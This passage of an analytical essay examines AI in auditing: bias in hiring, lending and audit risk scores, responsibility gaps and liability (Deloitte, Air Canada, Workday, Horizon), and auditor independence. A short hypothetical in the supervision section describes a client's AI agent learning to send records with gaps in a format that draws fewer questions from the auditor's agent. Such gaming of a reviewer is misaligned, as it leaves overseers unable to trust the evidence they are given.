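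Human recruiters do better in other settings. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares three methods on a real recruitment platform: recruiters searching a CV database, AI matching candidates to jobs, and a combination of the two. Recruiters produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and fairer still when people deliberated more. An employer that adopts AI to spend less time on each candidate may lose this benefit.

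The evidence from lending is also mixed. Robert Bartlett and colleagues, in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (2022), found that Black and Latino borrowers in the US paid higher mortgage rates than others who posed the same risk to the lender. At online lenders that relied on algorithms, the gap was similar to that at other lenders for one main type of mortgage and smaller for some loans of another type. *Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (2022) examined a lending platform where human evaluators approved women more often than men. This gap did not shrink over time, but it was smaller among repeat borrowers, which suggests that the evaluators adjusted their views when they could see a borrower's repayment history.

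Researchers can run an algorithm on 24,000 matched pairs, find a bias and test a correction, which nobody can do with a recruiter. But many employers can use the same algorithm, so one bias can affect an applicant's chances with all of them. If ten employers each reject 70% of applicants and decide independently, all ten reject only about 3% of applicants. If they all use the same model in the same way, that share can rise to 70%. Ten prejudiced recruiters would do less damage to any one applicant if their prejudices differed. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) finds that biases shared across language models produce unequal rates of systemic exclusion, in which an applicant is shut out across the market, ranging from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group. The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*, covered in the next section, concerns screening software that many large employers share.

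### Bias in audit risk scores

Auditors also use scores to decide whom and what to investigate. Much of the argument about bias in these scores is inferred from other fields, most convincingly in the case of fraud. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists financial auditing among the fields with "selective labels", where people learn the truth only about the cases they chose to examine. A model trained on detected frauds therefore learns past auditors' choices about where to look as well as the features of fraud.

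Suppose a firm's clients had 100 frauds, 60 involving false sales and 40 involving payments to fake suppliers. Auditors paid most attention to sales and found 48 of the sales frauds but only 8 of the supplier frauds. The firm trains a tool on these 56 cases, and the tool catches 90% of sales frauds and 10% of supplier frauds. It would catch about 79% in a test on detected frauds like those 56, but only 58% of the full mix of 100. If auditors then investigated only what the tool flagged, 54 of the next 58 frauds they found would involve sales, and retraining on these would make the tool even worse at catching supplier frauds.

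The invented numbers show how the problem would work but don't measure its size at any real firm. A firm could measure it by investigating a random sample of unflagged supplier payments, or by planting fictitious supplier frauds as well as false sales in its test data. In *Bias and ethics of AI systems applied in auditing*, a review of 83 publications, Murikah, Nthenge and Musyoka (2024) warn that invented anomalies reflect auditors' own opinions of what is suspicious, and that a tool with preset categories of anomaly may miss anything outside them.

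In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), Hadi Elzayn and colleagues estimated that the US tax authority audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although its selection process did not use race. Their simulations suggested that choosing the returns with the most underpaid tax would not have led to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, but that trying to avoid audits that found nothing, or focusing on wrongly claimed tax credits, tended to do so.

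External auditors examine companies and have different powers and aims, so these figures do not apply to them. The choice of goal still affects which cases their tools flag. A tool trained to avoid false alarms will favour familiar, easily proved errors, while one trained to find the largest misstatements may flag more doubtful cases. The more specific examples of discrimination in Murikah and colleagues' review are hypothetical. In one, a tool gives higher risk scores to companies with more diverse leaders because it associates the majority group with low risk.

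A tool built on data from large companies may also misjudge small ones. It is suspicious if the same person enters and approves a payment in a large finance department, but a company with two bookkeepers may have no alternative. If the tool wrongly flags 10% of such a company's 20,000 journal entries, instead of the 1% it flags at large clients, the auditor has 2,000 false alarms to check. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 333 hours. The company may have to pay for that time, or the auditor may be tempted to skip the checks. The tool could also fail to flag a £40,000 payment that would be trivial at a multinational but material at a small firm.

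Foreign companies could have similar problems. The rule from the first section that flags large entries posted on a Sunday would flag routine work in Egypt, where Sunday is a normal working day. A fixed rule is easy to find and change, but a learned model may contain many such assumptions that nobody wrote down. Published tests may not reveal these assumptions. *FinVerBench*, for example, uses the accounts of 43 large US companies.

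CCAB's draft statement recommends diverse training data and regular audits of AI systems. CCAB also wants accountants to press vendors for "model cards" that specify a tool's risks and biases. More varied data should help with small and foreign companies. It would help much less with undetected fraud, because records from more companies would still include only detected frauds.

An audit firm could check for bias by comparing results across its clients. If auditors confirm a problem in one in 100 flagged entries at large companies but only one in 400 at small ones, a flag is weaker evidence of a problem at a small company, and the firm should adjust the tool or tell its teams. A higher rate of flags at small companies would not be enough to show bias, because weaker controls may make errors more common there. If errors are more common there, the firm could not expect both equally meaningful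 flags and equal rates of false alarms, as with the two groups of borrowers. The firm would also have to plant errors at companies of both sizes, since confirmed flags do not show what the tool missed.

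## Who answers when an AI tool is wrong

An audit firm that finds its AI tool misses errors at small companies can correct the tool, but by then someone may have lost money because of a wrong audit opinion. Suppose a vendor's model misread the furniture wholesaler's leases, the auditors did not notice, and the company collapsed a year later owing far more rent than its accounts showed. The company's managers would still be responsible for the accounts. As for the audit, the junior who compared the dates could say the firm had approved the tool, and the partner could say she had no way to inspect it. The firm could blame an update by the vendor, and the vendor could reply that its customers had agreed to check everything.

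### Blame, accountability and liability

People use "responsibility" for at least three things, and someone can bear one without the others.

Moral blame is the criticism or resentment people deserve for what they did. It depends on what they knew and could have done differently. Professional accountability is the duty to explain one's work to a regulator or professional body, which can impose a fine or end a career. Legal liability is a duty that a court can enforce, often by ordering compensation.

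In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that UK auditors normally owe their legal duty to the company and its shareholders as a body, not to individuals who buy shares in reliance on the accounts. An investor who lost £50,000 on a listed company's shares therefore probably could not sue its auditors, although the FRC could fine them over the same audit. A party can also be liable without being to blame. For example, an employer normally has to pay for harm that an employee carelessly causes at work, even if it trained and supervised the employee well.

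### The argument for a responsibility gap

The idea that AI could leave nobody fairly answerable comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). He began with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator answers for what it does, because the manual gives her the knowledge to control it. If it does something else, the manufacturer answers.

Machines that learn upset this arrangement. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. Nobody ordered the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

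The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is fairly responsible for what a machine does only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over it.
2. With learning machines, there are some actions that neither the maker nor the user could predict or control.
3. Nobody is fairly responsible for the harm those actions cause.

Matthias added that the gap will widen because society will not give up such machines, which do work that simpler programs cannot. He also considered having an expert verify every output. This would defeat the purpose of a machine that diagnoses lung cancer where there is no pathologist, and a person cannot keep up with a machine that controls 16 lifts at once.

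The first premise is doubtful if it requires knowledge of the particular error. Matthias thought statistical knowledge was no use, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that this one will. But people are often responsible for risks they know only as percentages. If a model misreads 2% of leases, an engagement partner should expect about six wrong dates in 300 leases. She cannot tell which six, but if she signs without having any of the leases checked, she has taken a risk that she knew about or should have known about.

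If she had the leases checked properly and one error still got through, perhaps nobody deserves blame. That can happen without AI. Matthias described a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm through no fault of his own, and society bears the cost. An audit gives only reasonable assurance, so some audit errors have always been nobody's fault.

AI does change who is to blame for some mistakes. A junior who skips a page of a lease out of boredom deserves some blame, and the prospect of blame gives juniors a reason to read every page. A model doesn't deserve blame for skipping the page, so no one is at fault unless someone was careless in choosing, testing or supervising it.

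The second premise also holds only partly today. The lift learned while it carried passengers, whereas a language model usually stays the same between updates, so an audit firm can test one version and keep using it. But the vendor may replace that version, and an agent may save notes that change how it handles the next task. Matthias's point about neural networks still largely holds, since users mostly have to test a network to infer what it has learned.

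Even where the premise is true of a single output, somebody decided to use the system. Himmelreich (2019) argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can have enough control to be responsible for the harm it inflicts. Similarly, an engagement partner cannot control which date a model extracts from a lease, but she can decide whether to use the model for leases and how many to check. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility*, arguing that AI produces an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. That fits the wholesaler's audit, where at least four parties could have prevented the error, but it may not help the creditors much if each party can plausibly say that the others were more at fault.

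Matthias's claim that we cannot do without such machines is weaker for auditing than for planetary exploration. Auditors managed with samples and human readers until recently, so a firm that stops supervising a tool has chosen to save money. Matthias's own emphasis has also changed, and he told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. That argument is about powerful organisations escaping responsibility, and it depends on the assumption that somebody could bear it.

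### Accepting responsibility in advance

One way to close the responsibility gap is for someone to volunteer in advance to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) proposed this for military robots in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. Under their "blank check" responsibility, a person of high standing agrees beforehand to be responsible for whatever the robots do.

An engagement partner does something similar by signing an audit opinion. When the FRC published its guidance on generative AI and agents in March 2026, Mark Babington, its executive director of regulatory standards, said that "the firms and responsible individuals" remain accountable for audit quality, according to the governance magazine Board Agenda. The accountancy bodies agree. CCAB accepted full responsibility for the statement it had drafted with AI, and CalCPA tells auditors that they, not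 the vendor, are professionally responsible if they rely on wrong output without verifying it.

This has a large practical advantage. A regulator can ask the partner why she relied on a wrong date from a model without first finding out why the model gave it. The partner also knows beforehand that she will have to answer, which gives her a reason to test the tool or refuse to use it. She is well paid, partly for taking on that risk.

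Signing can oblige someone to explain what went wrong, help correct it and perhaps accept a penalty. But whether she deserves blame still depends on what she knew and did, including how careful she was.

A partner's acceptance of an AI tool's risks also means less if she had no real choice. KPMG's US firm plans to use its new platform in all its private company audits. A partner there can presumably ask for more checks, but she may find it much harder to keep the platform out of an audit altogether. The vendor of an underlying model may also change the model after she has agreed to use it, so she may be accepting a risk that nobody has described to her.

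### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish is concerned with cases where the person blamed had little control over what happened.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly a plane they were used to monitoring. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it sounded again whenever a pilot began to lower the nose. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and was replacing them,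 but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane. American news reports mostly blamed the pilots.

Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If it does so and the plane still crashes, the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed. US rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, however little of the flying the pilot does.

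Elish also applies the idea to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber's software misidentified the pedestrian, and the Volvo's own emergency braking was off because the car was in autonomous mode. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later found no basis for charging the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She bore some blame because she had been looking down instead of at the road, but she had not turned off the emergency braking.

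Both the rule that an engagement partner answers for the audit and the promise of a human in the loop resemble the rule that a pilot answers for the flight. If a vendor's instructions say that a professional must verify every output, the vendor can describe any harmful error as the professional's failure to verify, so the error never officially counts as a failure of the tool.

The comparison has limits. The pilots of Flight 447 had under five minutes, while a partner has weeks and can refuse to sign. Audit investigations also take years, which leaves time to trace the causes. Elish contrasts her cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see the malfunction, months of inquiry came before the publicity, and the manufacturer was blamed. A partner also shares in the firm's profits and usually has some say in running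 it. A junior given 20 hours to do 50 hours of checking is much more like the people Elish has in mind.

To apportion blame fairly for the misread leases, an investigator would have to look at what each party could decide:

| | What they could decide | When they would deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | How to train and update the model, and what to disclose | It changed the model without warning customers |
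| Audit firm | Which tool to use, how to test it, how much time to allow for review | It relied on January's tests after an update in March |
| Engagement partner | Whether the tool suited this audit, and how much to check | She signed without having any leases checked |
| Junior | How carefully to compare the dates | He recorded checks that he had not made |

Suppose the March update raised the model's error rate from 1% to 5%, so that 15 of the 300 dates were wrong instead of three. A random check of 60 leases would have had about a 97% chance of including at least one of the 15. If the partner had that check done and it missed them all, she was unlucky, and most of the blame belongs to the vendor or to the firm for missing the update. If she had no leases checked, her share of the blame depends on the firm's instructions. A partner who ignored an instruction to check is far more at fault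 than one whose firm had assured her that January's tests were enough.

Babington's statement covers both firms and individuals, which is the best protection against auditors becoming a "crumple zone" that takes the blame for an AI tool's errors. If a regulator disciplined only partners, firms would have little reason to pay for adequate review. The statement does not cover the vendor, which the FRC does not regulate as an auditor.

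### What vendors' contracts exclude

CalCPA states that vendor contracts universally disclaim liability for AI outputs used in professional services, and that judges or regulators have consistently rejected "I relied on the software" as a defence. It cites no contract or case for either claim, and "universally" is probably too strong, since a large audit firm can negotiate terms that a small one cannot. But the general pattern is common in other business software, where vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees.

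Such a cap can leave nearly all the loss with the audit firm. If the firm pays £200,000 a year for the lease model and settles a claim by the wholesaler's liquidator for £10 million, it can recover at most £200,000 of that from the vendor, even if the vendor's update caused the error. A UK court can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a vendor's standard terms, but it is less likely to help a large firm that had its own lawyers. The contract does not bind the wholesaler's creditors, but they would find it hard to sue the vendor for a purely financial loss because they had no dealings with it.

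Vendors have a reasonable argument for some limit on their liability. A vendor cannot see how carefully each customer checks the output or how large each audited company is. One bad update could affect thousands of audits in the same month, and a vendor that charges £200,000 a year could not pay £10 million to every customer. Insurers would also struggle to cover the losses, because the claims would all arrive together.

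That argument supports a cap on compensation, but it does not justify silence about faults. Only the vendor knows when it has changed the model, and it is often the first to hear from other customers that something is wrong. An audit firm that cannot negotiate a higher cap could still seek terms that would be little burden to an honest vendor. It could insist on notice before updates, prompt warning of known errors and the right to keep using a tested version, and it could ask for the cap not to apply if the vendor concealed a fault.

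Courts have hardly begun to test how far auditors are liable for mistakes involving AI. The consultancy NERA counted 17 US securities class actions with AI-related claims in 2025, 8% of all new filings, according to CalCPA. In most such cases, plaintiffs accuse companies of exaggerating what their AI can do. CalCPA describes claims against auditors for failing to evaluate AI-generated evidence as an emerging risk.

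### Deloitte's partial refund

The best-known AI failure at a Big Four firm involved consulting work, not an audit. Deloitte Australia charged the Australian government A$440,000, about US$290,000, to review the computer system that applies penalties to welfare recipients. After the government published the report in mid-2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the firm had used a generative AI model. The government said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

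There is no responsibility gap here, because Deloitte had promised a competent report. The client could demand its money back without knowing how a language model invents a reference. By 2025 such models were notorious for false references, so the errors were foreseeable, and anyone at the firm could have found them by looking the references up.

However, the partial refund went only to the department, which held the contract. The welfare recipients whose penalties the report concerned had no claim under that contract. An outsider found the errors after both the firm and the client had accepted the report. A partial refund is also a weak deterrent if a firm expects to save more than that by using AI across hundreds of projects.

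A similar case soon followed in Canada, where a newspaper in Newfoundland and Labrador reported in November 2025 that there were false citations in a health workforce plan that the province had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million to produce. Deloitte Canada said that it had not used AI to write the report but had used it selectively to support a small number of citations. It stood by the recommendations.

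Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, argues that large firms' recent failures to control hallucinations support deeper doubts about AI in auditing. The Deloitte cases are only indirect evidence of that, because consulting reports do not go through the same procedures as audits. But the cases weaken the assumption that a large firm's name on a document means someone has checked it. They also affect how an investigator should judge the next case, since a firm that makes the same mistake in 2027 will have had years of warning.

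### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website in 2022 after his grandmother died. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, which it said in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

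It was enough for the tribunal that Air Canada had put the chatbot's wrong answer on its website and that a customer had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal did not need to establish why the chatbot was wrong or what kind of software it was. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy appeared on another page, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust. The decision does not bind other courts, and Moffatt did not sue whoever supplied the software.

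*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the supplier of an AI tool. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' sites that used Workday's screening software, and that every employer turned him down. He sued Workday rather than the employers. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but let his claims about unequal effects proceed. She rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but accepted that it could be liable as the employers' agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to its software the traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. That reasoning would not cover a supplier whose program only applied criteria set by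 the employer, like a filter in a spreadsheet.

In May 2025 the judge gave preliminary approval for the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 could seek to join. Workday had told the court that its customers' use of the software led to about 1.1 billion rejected applications over that period.

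None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates. Mobley had to allege facts that would make Workday an agent if proved, and the court can reverse its preliminary approval of a collective action once it has seen more evidence. The agency theory still matters because it would make a vendor answerable to people outside its contracts. Workday and an employer can agree on who pays for a discrimination claim, but their agreement cannot waive an applicant's rights.

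The theory would be hard to extend to audit software because US discrimination laws protect individual applicants and cover agents, whereas an audit vendor's duties come mainly from its contract with the firm. The underlying idea is still somewhat persuasive, since a vendor whose AI agents decide which transactions an auditor will never look at does much more than supply a spreadsheet.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers are right

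Innocent people can be blamed for a machine's mistakes, as happened at the UK Post Office. From 1999 its branches used Horizon, ordinary accounting software, not AI, from the company that became Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster who ran it pay the difference, and often prosecuted. Over about 15 years, prosecutors obtained more than 900 convictions in cases that involved Horizon.

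English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that it was working properly. After the change, sub-postmasters had to cast doubt on a system whose error records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu. Seema Misra's lawyers tried repeatedly to obtain fuller records before her trial in 2010, after which the court jailed her while she was pregnant.

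In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch data remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and in 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was robust, but a system can be very reliable overall and still be poor evidence against a particular person. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce monthly accounts, and a bug creates a false shortfall in one set of accounts in 10,000. That is about 14 false shortfalls a year, or 216 over 15 years, from a system that is right 99.99% of the time. Prosecutors pick their cases from the shortfalls, not from all the accounts, so the strength of the evidence depends on what share of the shortfalls are false.

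AI tools that flag suspicious transactions could repeat the injustice on a smaller scale. In the earlier example of a million journal entries, only about one flagged entry in 106 was fraudulent, so a company that suspended the bookkeeper behind each flag would mostly punish innocent people. They would find it even harder to defend themselves than the sub-postmasters did, because an AI tool's error is harder to trace than a bug in ordinary code. The company should have to produce independent evidence, such as a bank record, before it accuses anyone. It should also have to show the accused how often the tool has been wrong.

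Horizon also bears on auditors' own accountability. EY audited the Post Office for many of these years, and in 2025 the FRC opened an investigation into several of those audits, with a particular focus on Horizon. Whatever the outcome, auditors cannot assume they have no responsibility for a client's software merely because they did not build it.

### When agents act with little supervision

With AI agents, the reviewer may see nothing until the work is done. As early as 2004, Matthias wrote that an agent acts beyond its creator's view, so the creator may not learn of a fault until much later. If the agents on an audit take 20,000 steps, approving each one at 30 seconds a step would take about 167 hours, and approvals made that quickly would mean little. A person can realistically control what the agents may do, which of their steps need approval and when they must stop.

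Blame should then depend more on how well people set those limits. Suppose an agent writes to the wholesaler's customers to confirm what they owe. Three letters bounce, and the agent looks up new addresses in a file that the sales director maintains, though nobody told it to use that file. The director has entered addresses that he controls, and he sends back forged confirmations. Auditing standards already require auditors to keep control of confirmation requests because managers might intercept them. A firm that let an agent take addresses from the client without checking them would have failed to guard against a well-known fraud, even if nobody expected the agent to do so, and that surprise would not excuse the firm.

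Other failures may be hard to foresee. Munoko and colleagues predicted that the client's systems and the auditor's might eventually communicate directly. Suppose the client's managers reward their agent for closing requests quickly, and it learns that the auditor's agent asks fewer questions when documents arrive in a certain format. It begins to send everything in that format, including records with gaps. If neither side intended this and both had tested their agents with reasonable care, Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame.

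Someone still has to bear the loss. It would be sensible to make the audit firm liable in advance for its AI agents, as it is for its staff, with insurance and a right to recover from the vendor where the vendor was at fault. The firm chose to use the agents and earns the fees, while the people harmed had no say. After the first few failures of each type of agent, firms would have less reason to be surprised, so fewer of that type's failures should count as blameless. But firms may keep deploying new types before anyone has learned how they fail.

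US regulators expect people to stay in charge. *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a PCAOB speech on the changing audit, uses the phrase "human-in-the-lead" and calls critical thinking and professional scepticism non-negotiable. In September 2026, PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis said that AI can do only part of an auditor's job and will make accounting stronger (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

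The limits on what AI can do may not last, given how fast agents are taking on work that juniors did a year or two ago, so the case for keeping some of the job human is stronger if it rests on accountability. A regulator can fine a partner, bar her from practice and require her to explain herself, and, as Elish notes, society cannot hold a machine to account in that way. People should therefore decide how far to rely on the agents, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether to sign, even if a model becomes better at all three, and they need the time and authority to say no.

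## Independence: when an auditor's AI tools create conflicts of interest

An engagement partner can refuse to sign an audit opinion, but she may be reluctant to do so if her firm hopes to sell software to the company. Independence rules are meant to keep such motives out of audits. AI makes the rules harder to apply because a tool that checks a company's accounts can also produce advice that the company's managers would pay for.

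### Independence of mind and in appearance

Ramanna's *Review of What Makes a Good Environment for Auditor Scepticism and Challenge* explains that the demand for audits comes from the separation of owners and managers. But the company pays the auditor, and its managers usually have some influence over the choice of firm. An auditor who finds a misstatement but doesn't report it does not help the owners.

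Suppose 10% of companies have materially misstated accounts, and auditors find 85% of the misstatements. If auditors never give a clean opinion on accounts they know are misstated, about 1.6% of accounts with a clean opinion are misstated. If they give in to managers half the time, about 6% are. An investor who thinks the two kinds of auditor are equally common, and cannot tell which kind signed the opinion, has to assume about a 3.9% chance of misstatement. Honest auditors' opinions therefore lose value when outsiders suspect that some auditors are compromised.

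The IESBA Code requires two kinds of independence. Independence of mind means reaching a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to doubt the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism.

An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing independent. The Accountant's *The UK Financial Reporting Council (FRC)* describes the scrutiny KPMG faced in 2009 for doing some of the internal audit work at Rentokil, a pest-control company, while also being its external auditor. Richard Chambers, then head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, said such arrangements erode public trust even if the law allows them, an objection that applies whether or not KPMG missed anything.

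A lack of independence can make audit work unusable. The law firm DAC Beachcroft describes a case in which one audit firm relied on the work of another, Firm X, which had also provided accounting services. The first firm knew about these services but missed the independence breach, and its instructions to Firm X cited an out-of-date ethical standard. It should not have relied on Firm X's audit work.

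### The FRC's guidance on insights from technology

On 16 November 2026 the FRC published *Ethics and Technology*, guidance on sharing what auditors' tools find. According to the FRC's *Ethical Guidance* page, it applies when auditors pass insights to a company's managers or to those charged with governance, usually the board and its audit committee, or give these people access to technology to obtain insights themselves. Umesh (2026) reports in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence* that auditors had asked for help in applying the FRC's Ethical Standard, which contains the UK's independence rules.

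*FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the FRC's guidance explains existing requirements and adds no new ones. The FRC expects the volume of AI-derived insights to rise. This seems likely, because once a tool has processed the whole ledger, further analysis takes almost no extra work. An auditor who would never have spent 40 hours studying a client's delivery routes can now do it in minutes.

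The FRC sees more risk when the work that produced an insight is not part of the audit. It discusses four threats: management, self-review, self-interest and familiarity.

A management threat arises when an auditor's insights effectively involve the auditor in running the company. The FRC's (2023) consultation draft of its Ethical Standard lists decisions that auditors must leave to managers, such as authorising transactions, directing staff and choosing which recommendations to follow. No safeguard is enough if an auditor takes such decisions. The draft adds that the threat is greater when managers are considering the audit firm's recommendation and have no alternative. An AI tool can easily put managers in that position. For example, if it gives each customer a credit score that nobody at the company can evaluate, managers formally decide whom to supply but have little basis for disagreeing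 with the score.

A self-review threat arises when auditors judge something that they or their tools helped to produce. They may trust it too much or be embarrassed to report that it is wrong. ACCA's inspections regularly find breaches of independence, and its *Audit Monitoring Review* lists self-review among the common problems.

According to Wraight, whether an insight creates a self-interest threat depends partly on its topic and source. The threat may be greater if the insight comes from new or proprietary technology that the company lacks, because outsiders may think the auditor is demonstrating the technology as a "basis for winning future work". *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) describes the guidance as a warning against overhyping AI to sell more services.

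An auditor who regularly gives managers insights unrelated to the audit, such as on delivery routes, can create a familiarity threat by looking like one of their advisers.

If an auditing standard requires auditors to tell the board about something, such as a significant weakness in internal control, doing so is not a non-audit service and does not threaten independence. The FRC does not expect auditors to document a formal consideration of every insight, and insights from work done to support the audit opinion will often need no formal review.

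This is a sensible way to limit paperwork, but 50 insights a year could create a familiarity threat even if each one is harmless. The 2023 draft requires firms to assess threats cumulatively as well as individually. A firm could do this with a simple log of what it shared, with whom and whether the audit needed the work.

### Whose view counts as an outsider's

How serious a threat is depends on how it would look to an "objective, reasonable and informed third party". The FRC's guidance (2024) describes this third party as someone who understands the roles of auditors, managers and boards but is not another practitioner. An informed investor or shareholder offers the best perspective.

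Firms have struggled with this test. The FRC found that many relied on assertions by their own practitioners, often with no obvious connection to what outsiders think. It suggested written guidance for common situations, staff training, and consulting an independent panel before or after decisions. Some firms already used some of these remedies, but the profession used none of them consistently.

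Guidance and training are inexpensive, but the firm's own bias can shape both. A panel that reviews past decisions can expose such bias. If it would have refused 12 of 40 arrangements that the firm approved, the firm is probably too lenient. Consulting the panel before a decision is more useful in a particular case, but lack of time or confidentiality may prevent it. Some firms form the panel from their own independent non-executives, who are better placed to judge than the partner who wants the sale. The firm still appoints and pays them, however, so including a few investors would bring the panel closer to the person the FRC describes.

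### Selling, licensing and hosting technology

The guidance is about UK rules. The IESBA Code applies more widely, and since its 2023 revisions it has treated some technology sales as services. If a firm sells, resells or licenses a tool that in effect performs a service for an audit client, the Code's limits on non-audit services apply as if the firm's staff had done the work.

The strictest rules bar a firm from taking on management responsibilities for any audit client. Under the Code, a firm does this if it hosts the client's data on the client's behalf, for instance by providing the only access to a financial system or by running its back-ups. Operating or monitoring the client's IT systems also counts. A firm may receive and keep data for the audit itself, so its audit platform can hold a copy of the ledger, but the client cannot rely on the platform to store its ledger.

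For public interest entities, which include listed companies, a firm may not provide a service that might create a self-review threat to the audit. Under the Code, a service might create this threat if its results might affect the accounts, the accounting records or the controls over them, and the audit team might then evaluate or rely on the firm's earlier work. No safeguard is enough in that case. For other clients, the firm may be able to use safeguards, such as having people outside the audit team do the work. Developing a product with an audit client and selling it jointly can also create a prohibited business relationship.

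Audit firms sometimes license a tool to another business, which then supplies it to a company they audit. ICAEW's *Technology products licensed to clients*, based on the FRC's 2019 standard, sets out criteria for deciding whether the auditor has a relationship with that final user. It contrasts two sales of a tool that calculates tax on overseas travel. In the first, the firm sells a generic, unbranded product for a one-off fee, and the product does not materially affect the final user's accounts. This sale would not by itself stop the firm from auditing the user. In the second, the firm designs the product for one particular user, which strongly suggests a relationship even though they have no contract.

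Regulators have punished independence breaches involving ordinary software. In 2019 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that PwC had exercised decision-making authority in designing and installing software related to an audit client's financial reporting. PwC paid more than $7.9 million to settle this and other independence charges, without admitting or denying the findings.

### From a list of late payers to a paid service

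Suppose a furniture wholesaler's auditor runs a tool over every invoice and bank receipt to test the company's estimate that it will lose £1.5 million on unpaid debts. The tool finds 40 customers who together owe £3 million and are more than 90 days late. The auditor gives the list to the finance director.

Sharing this list with the company raises little concern, because the audit needed the analysis and the company could have produced the list from its own ledger. If the list shows that nobody chases late payments, the auditor may have a duty to report the weakness. A management threat arises if the auditor adds that the company should stop supplying 12 of these customers and the finance director simply complies. The auditor can avoid this threat by providing the facts and leaving the decision to someone at the company who is able to make it.

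In March the auditor offers the company free live access to the tool, which scores customers on how likely they are to pay late. The credit manager now checks the scores every morning and uses them to set credit limits. The auditor's software is monitoring what customers owe the company all year, which is a management threat.

It also creates a self-review threat, because at year-end the auditor must judge the company's credit controls and loss estimate, which both now depend on the auditor's tool. If the tool rates a failing hotel chain as safe, the company will set aside too little for the chain's debts, and the auditor may not notice because its own software produced the rating. The free access also creates a self-interest threat, since it looks like a trial for a later sale.

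Live access could also weaken the audit by letting a dishonest manager test false invoices to see which ones the tool flags. Umesh reports that the FRC also wants to prevent insights that could compromise auditors' ability to meet their statutory responsibilities.

The auditor could replace live access with a read-only copy of the year-end results that expires when the audit finishes, which would be close to sharing the original list. Someone must make sure the access ends. Under the FRC's 2023 draft, a firm cannot treat a breach as inadvertent if its own ineffective procedures caused it, and a forgotten login could easily be such a breach.

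Finally, the auditor proposes a subscription at £60,000 a year, on top of its £300,000 audit fee. This increases the self-interest threat, because a partner who disputes the company's estimate risks losing both fees. Regular calls between the firm's support staff and the credit manager could add a familiarity threat. But the management and self-review threats arose when access was free, so a firm that checks independence only when it sends an invoice will do so after those threats have arisen.

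If the wholesaler is listed, the Code rules out the subscription, because the tool affects the accounts and the auditors would have to evaluate its results. If it is private, the firm might propose having a separate team run the service. This safeguard is weaker for AI than for human consultants. Two teams of people may notice different things, but if both use the same model, the audit team can repeat the service team's mistake. The losses on unpaid debts also exceed the £1 million materiality threshold, so an informed investor would probably object. The wholesaler should buy the service from another supplier or change its auditor.

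### What companies and investors would lose

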